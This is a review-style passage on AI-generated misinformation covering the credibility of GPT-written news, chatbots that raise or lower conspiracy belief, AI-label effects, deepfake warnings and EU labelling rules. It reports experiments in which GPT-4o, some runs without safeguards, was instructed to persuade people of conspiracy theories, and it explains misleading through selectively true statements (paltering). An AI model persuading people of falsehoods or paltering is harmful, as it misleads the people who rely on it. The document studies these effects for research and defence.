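Experiments on this question began with much weaker models. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, gave GPT-2 the first one or two sentences of a *New York Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean ship and had it write the rest. Readers found the smallest version's stories much less credible than the newspaper's, but found those from the medium and large versions about as credible, and in one case more so.

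Credible stories did not necessarily change minds. In another experiment, people read original or GPT-2 stories about immigration, and neither kind changed their attitudes to immigration. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* reports that readers could spot factual or grammatical errors in the machine's text and still conclude that a story was authentic.

In one later study, people rated false posts by GPT-3 as more accurate than false posts by humans, but in another they rated AI-generated fake news about COVID-19 as less accurate. *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) describes both studies and reports a much larger experiment with 27,227 people in 27 European countries.

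Each participant read eight short news items about the war in Ukraine. Four were true and four were false, and in each group two came from human sources and two from GPT-4o. The researchers did not tell participants which were which. Participants rated how real each item seemed and how likely they were to share it, each on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Comparison | Seemed real | Would share |
|---|---|---|
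| True news | 2.60 | 1.93 |
| False news | 2.15 | 1.76 |
| AI-generated news | 2.40 | 1.86 |
| Human-written news | 2.34 | 1.84 |

Whether an item was true mattered far more than whether a human or an AI wrote it. AI-generated items seemed more real than human-written ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, but the difference was tiny in every country. People who were better at recognising false news, such as those with more education, also responded almost identically to the human and AI versions.

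The experiment tested more than writing, because GPT-4o also produced the pictures for its items, while the human-written items had ordinary news photographs. The researchers wrote or generated everything in English and then had local experts translate it. Most participants therefore read a human translation of the AI's text, which may have removed differences in style. Participants also saw no story more than once, so the experiment did not test the effect of reading the same falsehood in many versions.

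### The missing experiment

To find out whether machine paraphrasing leaves a larger belief echo, researchers would need to combine repetition with correction. They could use the bribery story and a fictional candidate, so that nobody begins with an opinion, and randomly assign people to five groups:

| Group | Posts about the bribe | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Never exposed | None | No |
| Copied, uncorrected | The same post on several days | No |
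| Copied, corrected | The same post on several days | Yes |
| Reworded, uncorrected | A different version each time | No |
| Reworded, corrected | A different version each time | Yes |

All four exposed groups should see the same number of posts, at the same times, from the same apparent number of accounts. Participants in every group would rate the candidate and estimate how likely it is that the bribe took place and how many other people believe it did, soon after the correction and again several weeks later. Using different people for the two tests would prevent the first answers from influencing the second.

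The extra echo from rewording is the difference between the two remaining effects:

(never exposed − reworded, corrected) − (never exposed − copied, corrected) = copied, corrected − reworded, corrected

Two corrected groups are enough to show whether rewording makes a difference, because the never-exposed average cancels out when they are compared. The never-exposed group is still needed to show whether there is an echo at all.

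The difference may well be small. With about 400 people per group, as in the experiment by Dash and colleagues, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2. For d = 0.1, they would need nearly 1,600 people in each of the two corrected groups.

It is not obvious which group would show the larger echo. If reworded posts create a stronger impression of consensus, readers may see a correction as a lone dissent. They may also fail to connect the correction with every version of the claim. Dash and colleagues cite research by Gratton and others in which false information was harder to debunk after its gist was repeated than after it was repeated verbatim. But Kemp and colleagues found that repetition can help people remember a correction, though they did not compare copied with reworded headlines.

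Each step is practical on its own. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested corrections of misleading articles that researchers had assembled from ChatGPT's statements. Researchers can also contact participants again later, as in *Debriefing works*, where the share of fake stories that people falsely remembered as real events fell from 12 percent in the original study to 7.25 percent at a follow-up after debriefing.

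Simulated participants would be cheaper than human ones, but they are not yet a reliable substitute. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) had language models act as social media users, read a series of posts and rate how true repeated and new statements were. The size and type of the repetition effect depended on the model. A simulated version of the missing experiment could therefore give a different result for each model, without showing which result matches people.

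## Can false beliefs created by a chatbot be corrected?

False beliefs created by a chatbot can be corrected, at least within the same session. After a chatbot had made people more inclined to believe a conspiracy theory, a corrective conversation with another chatbot brought their belief below its starting level. Nobody knows whether that correction lasts or leaves a belief echo, because the researchers asked only about belief, and only immediately after the correction. Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs that people already hold, in one case for at least two months, but they don't seem to make people better at spotting falsehoods on their own.

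### A chatbot that argues for conspiracy theories

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as one about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and rated how likely it was to be true on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed only people who answered between 25 and 75, which left out firm believers and firm sceptics. Participants then had a text conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers instructed it to argue for the theory with a random half of the participants and against it with the rest.

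Everyone then rated the theory again. Next, people who had heard the case for it read a notice that the chatbot might have misled them, and answered questions to show that they understood. They then talked to another chatbot, which had the transcript of their first conversation and instructions to rebut the false claims in it in detail. Finally, they rated the theory a third time.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The third added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows average changes in belief, in points.

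| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory | Correction of the case for it | Final belief compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | −12.1 | +13.7 | −17.7 | −5.8 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | −14.6 | −3.2 |
| Standard, accurate claims only | −11.2 | +4.8 | – | – |

The last three columns do not add up exactly (13.7 − 17.7 is −4.0, not −5.8), probably because the figures come from different statistical models.

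In the first two experiments, the chatbot was on average about as good at raising belief as at lowering it. OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference, although newer models may behave differently. Despite the similar averages, 16 percent of people in the first experiment who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8 percent of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory more often persuaded people that it might have some truth to it.

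### Does it help to demand accurate claims?

Instructing the model to be accurate cut the increase in belief from 11.9 points to 4.8 and left the arguments against conspiracy theories about as effective as before. The increase was smaller partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In many of these, it began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

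In the other 85 percent, belief must have risen by about 8 points to produce the overall average. That is about two thirds of the increase in the second experiment. (The paper gives 67 percent as the size of the reduction, but its other figures imply that this is the share that remained.)

A chatbot can mislead people without saying much that is false. The researchers used another AI system to rate the accuracy of each factual claim from 0 to 100. With the accuracy instruction, the average was 90 for conversations supporting a theory and 91 for those opposing one. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. For example, a chatbot could tell our voter that the candidate met the builder twice and later voted for his project. If both statements were true, a fact-checker who looked only for false sentences would find nothing to correct. A useful correction would have to add what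 the chatbot left out, perhaps that the whole council voted for the project.

### Why did no echo appear?

The starting level of belief is a poor baseline for judging recovery, because participants could end below it and still be influenced by the false case. They began unsure, and the corrective conversation probably gave them new evidence against the theory. Such evidence lowers belief even in people who have not been misled. In the first experiment, participants who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, while those who heard the false case and then its correction ended only 5.8 points below.

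The difference between these groups is 6.3 points, and in the second experiment it is 9.7. Part of each difference may be influence that the false case kept after correction. The conversations also differed, which may have contributed, since one chatbot argued against the whole theory and the other concentrated on the earlier chatbot's false claims. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the same rebuttal to people who had heard the false case and people who had not.

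Even so, the correction clearly worked well, and it had advantages that corrections rarely have. It came within minutes, before participants could forget the details, repeat the claims to friends or think of further reasons to believe them. It was also detailed and personal, because the corrective chatbot had access to exactly what each participant had heard. A newspaper that corrects the bribery story doesn't know which parts each reader found convincing.

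The researchers also admitted the deception, which gave participants a reason to discount the first chatbot's arguments. But an admission is probably not enough, since John Bullock's participants still disapproved of a candidate after learning that the experimenter had invented his positions. Only Bullock's experiment found a lasting effect, possibly because he measured disapproval while Costello's team measured belief.

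All the corrected participants received every part of the correction, so the experiments cannot show which part mattered most. Comparing a brief notice with the full conversation, and an immediate correction with one given a week later, would help to answer this.

### What did the researchers measure after the correction?

The study measured belief only in the theory that the participant had discussed, and only immediately, so the final rating does not show whether the belief later returned.

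Before the correction, participants also rated their trust in AI and their belief in other conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, trust rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for their theory, and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against it. People also rated the chatbot that supported their theory as more informative and collaborative. Belief in other conspiracy theories rose too.

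The researchers did not repeat these questions after the correction, so the experiments cannot show whether it undid all the harm. Learning about the deception may have removed the extra trust, or people may have blamed one bad chatbot and continued to trust AI in general. Belief in other theories may also have stayed slightly higher, since the correction dealt with only one of them.

The researchers also cannot rule out a belief echo, because they did not ask how participants felt about the people and organisations accused in the theory.

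### Chatbots as correctors

Earlier work had shown that chatbots could weaken beliefs people held before the experiment. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then responded to that evidence in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

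Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and detected no change since the end of the conversation. About 14 percent did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the estimated effect would be 12.7 points. The effect was unusually durable compared with that of the written corrections in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' study, which lost about half their benefit in a month.

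The paper later needed correcting. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers told *Science* about inconsistencies in how they had screened participants. The public dataset also had problems. The researchers say that their findings hold up in a reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026 they released corrected files as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the researchers still find a reduction of about 20 percent that lasts two months. The point estimates above come from the original paper and may differ slightly in the corrected version.

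Evidence seems to matter more than the novelty of talking to a machine. *Just the facts*, a follow-up experiment with 1,297 people, tested eight versions of the conversation. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) reports that the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade people without facts or rational arguments, but remained when it supplied facts without trying to persuade. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that chatbots succeed despite people's awareness that they are AI.

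In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics in conversation, and it was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. A chatbot that half the public regards as partisan may therefore be less effective at correcting false political claims.

### Conspiracy theories about recent events

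A chatbot can draw on decades of evidence about the Kennedy assassination, but it has much less evidence about a new rumour. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested a chatbot against new conspiracy theories in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The two experiments included 472 and 1,042 people with conspiratorial views about the attacks. Some discussed their views with a Google model that tried to change their minds, some read a list of 15 checked facts, and some debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

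After the Trump attack, the corrective conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the chat about pets did, and after the Kirk killing, by 7.5 points more. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did, respectively. These effects are about half as large as those in the 2024 study. When little was known about Trump's attacker, the model relied less on facts and more often advised people to wait for evidence and use credible sources.

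AI correctors can also be wrong about recent events. In 34 conversations, the model produced the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered. The main analysis included these conversations, and excluding them hardly changed the immediate results. Outside an experiment, however, an error about such a well-known death could spread a new falsehood or make people distrust the corrector's accurate statements.

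The follow-up surveys covered different events, so they cannot show whether the original corrections lasted. Two months after the first attack on Trump, people who had received the corrective conversation were less likely to hold conspiratorial views about a second assassination attempt. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on such views about a later shooting at a church in Michigan. General belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the study.

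### Do people learn to spot falsehoods themselves?

Someone who learns that one rumour is false may be no better at judging the next. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

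The chatbot improved accuracy on the items being discussed by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in the last week than in the first, mainly because people missed more fakes. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points over the same period, which could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that the conversations did not teach a lasting skill, but weak evidence that they damaged one, because no group did the same tasks without a chatbot and boredom or fatigue could explain the decline. The 21-point gain also probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use. The researchers tested the system on 55 news items and removed the six it misjudged, so participants never faced a chatbot arguing for an answer it had got wrong in testing.

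Rani and colleagues found that people did better on their own after the chatbot asked them guiding questions, and suggest that this approach might build skills. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested a similar chatbot in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants saw genuine photographs with false captions. The chatbot took them through five steps, such as comparing the caption with the picture and checking the source, and gave its verdict only at the end. Other groups received links to sources, a written explanation or no correction.

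The chatbot slightly improved people's ability to tell true items from false ones (d = 0.10, from about 2,200 people). The effects of the written explanation (0.04) and the links (0.02) were not statistically detectable. All three corrections made people a little less willing to share false items, by about 0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations. When people judged items without help a week later, none of the corrected groups was detectably better at telling true from false.

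Jaidka and colleagues argue that the chatbot group's score declined, particularly in India and Singapore. Across all three countries, it fell by 0.10 points more than the control group's on a five-point scale, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The effects also did not detectably differ between countries, which is a reason to give little weight to the larger declines in India and Singapore.

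These results are compatible with the lasting reductions in belief in the 2024 study. That study measured belief again in a theory people had discussed at length, whereas these experiments mostly tested whether people could apply a checking method to new items. Similarly, in Corbett and Tangen's experiment, a conversation about one myth did not detectably reduce belief in others.

### Can a chatbot correct its own mistakes?

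Sometimes only the chatbot that gave someone false information is in a position to correct it. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly bot called Drew about their day, food and hobbies. Drew also made a false statement about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Either Drew, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a web page later corrected the statement.

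| Source of the correction | Fall in belief (7-point scale) | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Belief fell by similar amounts in all three groups, but people trusted Drew more if Drew made the correction. Many said that admitting a mistake seemed honest. Some of the others reinterpreted Drew's earlier friendliness as a way of covering up a lie.

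Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to a chatbot's credibility, but it may only have reduced the damage. The experiment cannot distinguish the two, because participants did not rate Drew's trustworthiness before the error and no group talked to a version of Drew that made no mistakes. The groups were also small, and the experiment took place in one session.

It is also unclear whether the extra trust is desirable. A user who sees a chatbot correct one error may reasonably expect it to correct others, but may also stop checking for errors it misses. Drew's mistakes were about harmless facts concerning food and sleep. If Drew had falsely accused a candidate of bribery, people might have forgiven Drew and still liked the candidate less.

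### Conversation or a written correction?

Corbett and Tangen made the most useful comparison. They recruited 375 people who believed a myth about psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10 percent of our brains. One group talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, about the myth they believed most strongly. A second group read a textbook-style passage of similar length on the same subject, and a third talked with the model about a neutral topic. The table shows average belief in the myth, on a scale from 0 to 100, for people who completed every survey.

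| Group | Before | Right after | After 10 days | After 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Neutral conversation | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

After adjustment for starting belief, the conversation beat the passage by 9.8 points immediately afterwards, 12.2 points after ten days and 8.1 points after two months. The last difference was not statistically significant, and Corbett and Tangen describe the two methods as converging. But 8.1 is not much smaller than 9.8, so the advantage may well have lasted, and the study may have been too small to confirm it.

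The corrective conversation's lead over the neutral conversation shrank from 36.6 points to 20.0, so about 55 percent remained, compared with about 44 percent for the passage. These shares are similar to those for written fact-checks. About two thirds of the conversation's lost lead came from a fall in belief in the neutral group, which had received no correction, so only part of the loss reflects people returning to their old beliefs. The researchers had picked each person's most strongly held myth, and extreme ratings tend to become more moderate when people answer again.

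Some of these studies compared conversations with written texts that could have been stronger. Corbett and Tangen's passages addressed the myths indirectly, and the list of facts about the Trump and Kirk attacks didn't address anyone's particular theory. The conversations were both more direct and more personal, so we can't tell how much of their advantage came from the exchange itself. When Sen and Lee used similar content in a conversation and on a web page, belief fell by about the same amount in both cases.

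Jaidka and colleagues compared a chatbot with a closer alternative, a written fact-check of the false item itself. The chatbot's immediate benefit was only slightly larger, and after a week neither method had a detectable benefit. A written correction can also be much quicker. At the reading speeds in Wong and colleagues' experiment, a 60-word correction takes about 17 seconds to read, while the conversations in the 2024 study took about eight minutes. For a rumour that people have only just encountered, a short correction may achieve most of the benefit of a conversation. The case for a conversation is stronger when someone has believed a theory for years and has their own reasons for it, because a chatbot, unlike a standard text, can respond to those reasons.

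## Do labels and warnings stop false content from influencing people?

Labels and warnings can weaken the influence of false content, but in experiments so far no single one has reliably removed it. Telling readers that AI wrote a text hardly changes how much the text persuades them. Telling viewers that a particular video is a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI, works better. Even so, when the video showed a fake confession, about half of the viewers who believed the warning still judged the person guilty because of the video. General reminders that fakes exist can make people doubt real news as well.

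### Three messages that people often confuse

An origin label identifies content as made by AI. A falsity warning identifies a particular claim or recording as false, while a general warning only alerts people that fakes exist.

| Message | Example | What the voter learns about the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Origin label | "AI wrote this article." | Nothing directly |
| Falsity warning | "This article is false. There was no bribe." | It did not happen |
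| General warning | "Beware of fake articles about candidates." | The story might be false |

A label that identifies a text as AI-written is a reason to doubt it only if the reader thinks AI is less reliable than people, since a language model can report a real bribe accurately and a journalist can invent one. An AI label on a video is closer to a warning that the content is false, because if AI generated a confession, the person never made it. But the warning only removes the video as evidence, and the person could still be guilty.

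### Does it matter whether readers know that AI wrote a text?

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

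Support rose by 9.7 points on average. The increase was 0.1 points larger with the AI label than with no label (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), and 1.0 point smaller than with the human label (−2.9 to 0.8). Neither difference was statistically significant. Compared with no label, the AI label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the message's effect.

Of the participants who saw the AI label, 95 percent believed it, so they had not simply overlooked it. Leaving out people who doubted the label they saw widened the gap between the AI and human labels to 1.8 points, which was still not quite detectable. Older people, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

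The experiment does not show how a label affects false text, because the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages. Readers have no obvious reason to resist an accurate message because of who wrote it. The word "expert" may also have offset some people's distrust of AI. Thirty-one percent of the people who saw no label thought AI had written the message, which weakens the comparison between them and the people who saw a label.

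Other studies have found that labels can lower people's opinion of a message or its source. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. In another, people who learned that AI had written some advice thought the source was less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. The results may conflict partly because the studies measured different things, since a reader can call a message unconvincing and still change their mind as much as other readers do.

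Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found a similar split in a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Participants read a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. For half of them, the article ended with a small "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated it.

| Outcome | Change with the label | Scale |
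|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | −0.16* | 5 points |
| Interest in the policy | −0.10* | 4 points |
| Support for the policy | −0.02 | 5 points |
| Concern about online misinformation | −0.01 | 5 points |

*Statistically distinguishable from zero.

The label made the article seem slightly less accurate but did not detectably change support for the policy. This result is weaker evidence about persuasion than the American experiment, because every participant read an article and gave an opinion only afterwards. The article may not have changed anyone's view, in which case the label had no effect to reduce.

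Half the participants had first read a short text explaining what generative AI is and how news organisations use it. The label lowered perceived accuracy less for these readers. Unfamiliarity with AI may therefore explain part of the label's effect, so the effect could shrink as people get used to AI. In 2024, just over half of those asked said they had heard little or nothing about generative AI in recent months, or weren't sure.

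### A misleading article under ChatGPT's name

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested labels on misleading text. In two experiments with 1,223 Americans, participants read an article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The byline named either ChatGPT or a human, Alex Kennedy. In the second experiment, the article included invented experts and statistics.

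The article changed people's views under either name. In both experiments, it changed them slightly more under ChatGPT's name, though chance could explain the difference. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information, had no detectable effect.

The second experiment compared two stronger measures. One group read a passage explaining that AI can be biased and invent evidence, and then read the article. Another group read the article and then a 77-word correction stating that fact-checkers had found several of the article's arguments misleading and summarising the case against the theory. A third group read both the passage and the correction.

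| Added to the article | Share of its influence removed |
|---|---|
| Passage about AI beforehand | 30%* |
| Correction afterwards | 43% |
| Both | 76% |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

These shares are rough estimates from the published test statistics, whose square roots are proportional to the differences between groups of equal size. No influence was detectable after both measures, but the evidence that none remained was weak.

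The passage lowered people's trust in AI, but they still relied on the article. They may not have known enough economics to see which arguments were wrong, and a warning about the author did not help them do so. The correction, which was the only one of these messages to address the article's claims, helped at least in part.

### Warnings on deepfake confessions

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on video. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute clip in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. The control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

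Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read a general warning that deepfake videos exist. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The table shows the averages from the second experiment, which also used a real recording of an actor making the same confession.

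| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Confession hidden by noise | −0.29 | – | – |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as damaging as the real confession. It raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points compared with the control group. The specific warning removed 1.52 points, or about 63%, of this increase and left 0.91 (d = 0.60). Each of these groups had only 34 to 48 people, so the true share could easily be larger or smaller. The first experiment had no unwarned deepfake group, but its warned viewers gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group.

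In the third experiment, British participants watched a vegan influencer confess that someone had seen her eating a burger. Those who saw a deepfake with a specific warning gave an average rating of 1.04, compared with 2.00 for those who saw a real recording without a warning. The experiment had no version with the confession hidden, so it cannot show how much influence remained after the warning.

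The researchers also looked separately at people who saw a warning and then said that the video was a deepfake.

| Experiment | Viewers who thought the deepfake was fake | Average guilt rating | Judged the person guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 0.87 | 54% |
| 2 (either warning) | 47 | 0.43 | 45% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.67 | 50% |

In the first two experiments, only 12 and 10 percent of the control groups judged Carter guilty because of what they saw. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the difference, since participants answered within minutes of reading the warning.

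### How close is this to a belief echo?

These experiments are the closest parallel so far to a belief echo from AI-made content. They concern an accusation against a person, and the researchers asked separately whether viewers believed the warning. Two of them also have a baseline group that never heard the confession. Most of the studies of AI-written text lack at least one of these features. For example, the trickle-down experiments had a baseline group, but the researchers did not report whether participants accepted the correction.

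Still, the results do not quite establish an echo in Thorson's sense. Guilt is a belief about what Carter did, and a viewer who knows the video is fake but thinks he took a bribe still believes the accusation. Participants in the first experiment also judged whether he was suitable for public office, which is closer to an attitude. Warned viewers found him much less suitable than the control group did (d = 1.02), but that comparison includes viewers who thought the video was real.

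Some of the viewers who thought the video was fake may have been unsure. The researchers grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together when they classified answers, so someone who said "maybe yes" could count as believing the warning. That person could reasonably remain a little suspicious.

The attention check may have made the remaining influence look larger. To stay in the first two experiments, people who saw the confession had to remember where Carter said he had hidden the money. Some might have failed this check because the warning led them to ignore the video, so the researchers would have excluded people the warning had protected.

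Finally, participants were judging a fictional man in a fictional deepfake. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story, the way a film audience accepts that a character committed a murder. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in participants' written explanations but could not rule it out.

Results may also differ for text, where a warning could work better or worse than on video. A video seems to show the accused confessing in person, whereas an article only reports an accusation, and readers may find a report easier to dismiss than something they feel they saw. But people also use flaws in a video to confirm a warning. Between 62 and 80 percent of those who thought the deepfakes were fake mentioned something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, while only 20 to 43 percent mentioned the warning. A well-written false article offers no such clues, and even detection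 software often misses short reworded posts, so readers would have to rely more on the label.

An experiment could settle this by presenting the same false confession as a deepfake, a transcript and a news report, all with the same warning that the material was fake and that the accusation was false.

### Does it help to discredit the witness?

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) followed up this work in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, with two experiments of 1,250 British participants each. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake in which a woman said she had recognised a local politician as the driver. Some first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false. The control group saw no video.

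In the first experiment, the witness spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. The researchers expected the Indian accent to make her less credible, because earlier studies had found such a bias. Instead, people believed the Indian-accented version more. The researchers suspect that British viewers were better at noticing unnatural speech in a familiar accent. The warning reduced but did not eliminate the video's influence, and it worked about equally well with both accents.

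In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with convictions for fraud. The test statistics imply that when the witness was the doctor, the warning removed about a third of the video's influence on judgements of guilt. Discrediting the witness without a warning removed about two fifths. The two together removed roughly half, so each measure added much less to the other than it achieved alone.

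Even with the warning, people blamed the politician more if the supposed witness was a doctor. That is odd if they had fully accepted the warning, because a real person's good character is not evidence for words she never said. Some may have doubted the warning because it described the content only as "likely" to be false. Others may have kept believing the accusation because the warning didn't identify another driver, which left the crash unexplained, just as a bare retraction leaves the warehouse fire unexplained.

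Spearing and colleagues do not recommend attacking the person in a deepfake, who may also be a victim. They also point out that their warning stayed on the screen by itself for at least five seconds. A small label on a social media post would be easier to miss.

### What do warnings cost?

In the experiment with John Carter, the general warning lowered the guilt rating for the deepfake almost as much as the specific warning did. But it also lowered the rating for the real confession, from 2.18 to 1.49, without making people detectably more likely to think that either video was fake. They seem to have become less willing to rely on video evidence in general, and Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using such warnings.

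In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found signs of a similar drawback for news. They split 897 Canadians into three groups. One group watched a two-minute video about how people can use AI tools to create political disinformation, with a fake report of Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes as the example. Another watched a video about making art with the same tools, and the third watched no video. Everyone then saw eight headlines with pictures, half genuine and half made with AI, and judged whether each event had happened.

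People who had watched the disinformation video called more of the items fake, whether or not the items were fake (odds ratio 1.16). If people would otherwise call half of all items fake, this would raise that share to about 54 percent. The video did not make them better at telling genuine items from false ones. The group that watched the art video fell in between and did not differ detectably from either of the other groups.

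The evidence for this drawback is only suggestive. The main analysis appears to treat a person's eight answers as independent, which makes a result look more certain than it is. When the researchers instead calculated each person's overall tendency to say "fake", the three groups did not detectably differ (p = 0.12).

If the effect is real, it matters more outside the experiment, where most news is true. If 95 of every 100 news items someone sees are accurate, a warning that increases doubt equally for all items would lead the person to reject 19 more true items for every additional false one. General warnings also had no reliable benefit in the meta-analysis of the illusory truth effect, so the case for using them is weak.

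Specific warnings can do harm when they are wrong. Calling the real John Carter confession a deepfake lowered his guilt rating to 1.29, compared with 2.18 without a warning. A guilty politician could therefore gain by persuading a platform to label a real video as fake. In the third experiment, however, a false label on the influencer's real confession had no detectable effect.

Labels that identify text as AI-written can also weaken accurate messages. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of health research, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which corrections were less persuasive when labelled as AI-written, although strong arguments partly made up for this. The review also reports that Ballot and colleagues' chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought they were talking to a human. A fact-checking organisation that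 discloses its use of AI may therefore make its corrections less effective.

### What does the law require?

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, creates two duties that matter here. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to meeting them:

- Companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the output in a form that software can detect. This covers text, images, audio and video.
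- Organisations that use such systems must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

The code has separate provisions for satire and fiction, and for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. It also offers an optional EU icon for labels.

The transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

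These duties require disclosure that AI was involved, whether or not the content is true, so an accurate AI-written summary of a council meeting may need a label while a false bribery story written by a human does not. For text, the evidence suggests that labels will show readers who or what wrote an article but do little to protect them if it is false. For deepfakes, a prominent label should prevent some of the harm, perhaps between a third and three fifths of it if the experiments are a good guide.

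The law also depends on people obeying it. The operators of DC Weekly, the Russian propaganda site, had good reason to hide their use of AI. If only honest publishers label their AI content, readers may take a missing label as a sign that a story is reliable. Spearing and colleagues cite research that found this "implied truth effect" with warnings on misleading content, though other studies found that warnings made people more suspicious of everything. Machine-readable marks could help platforms find unlabelled material if propagandists use a system that adds the marks and do not remove them.

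Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that regulators consider removing or banning harmful deepfakes, because the videos can still influence people who have been warned about them. Removal would protect people who have not yet seen a video, but those who have would still need a correction.

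## How do corrected errors persist in text written by language models?

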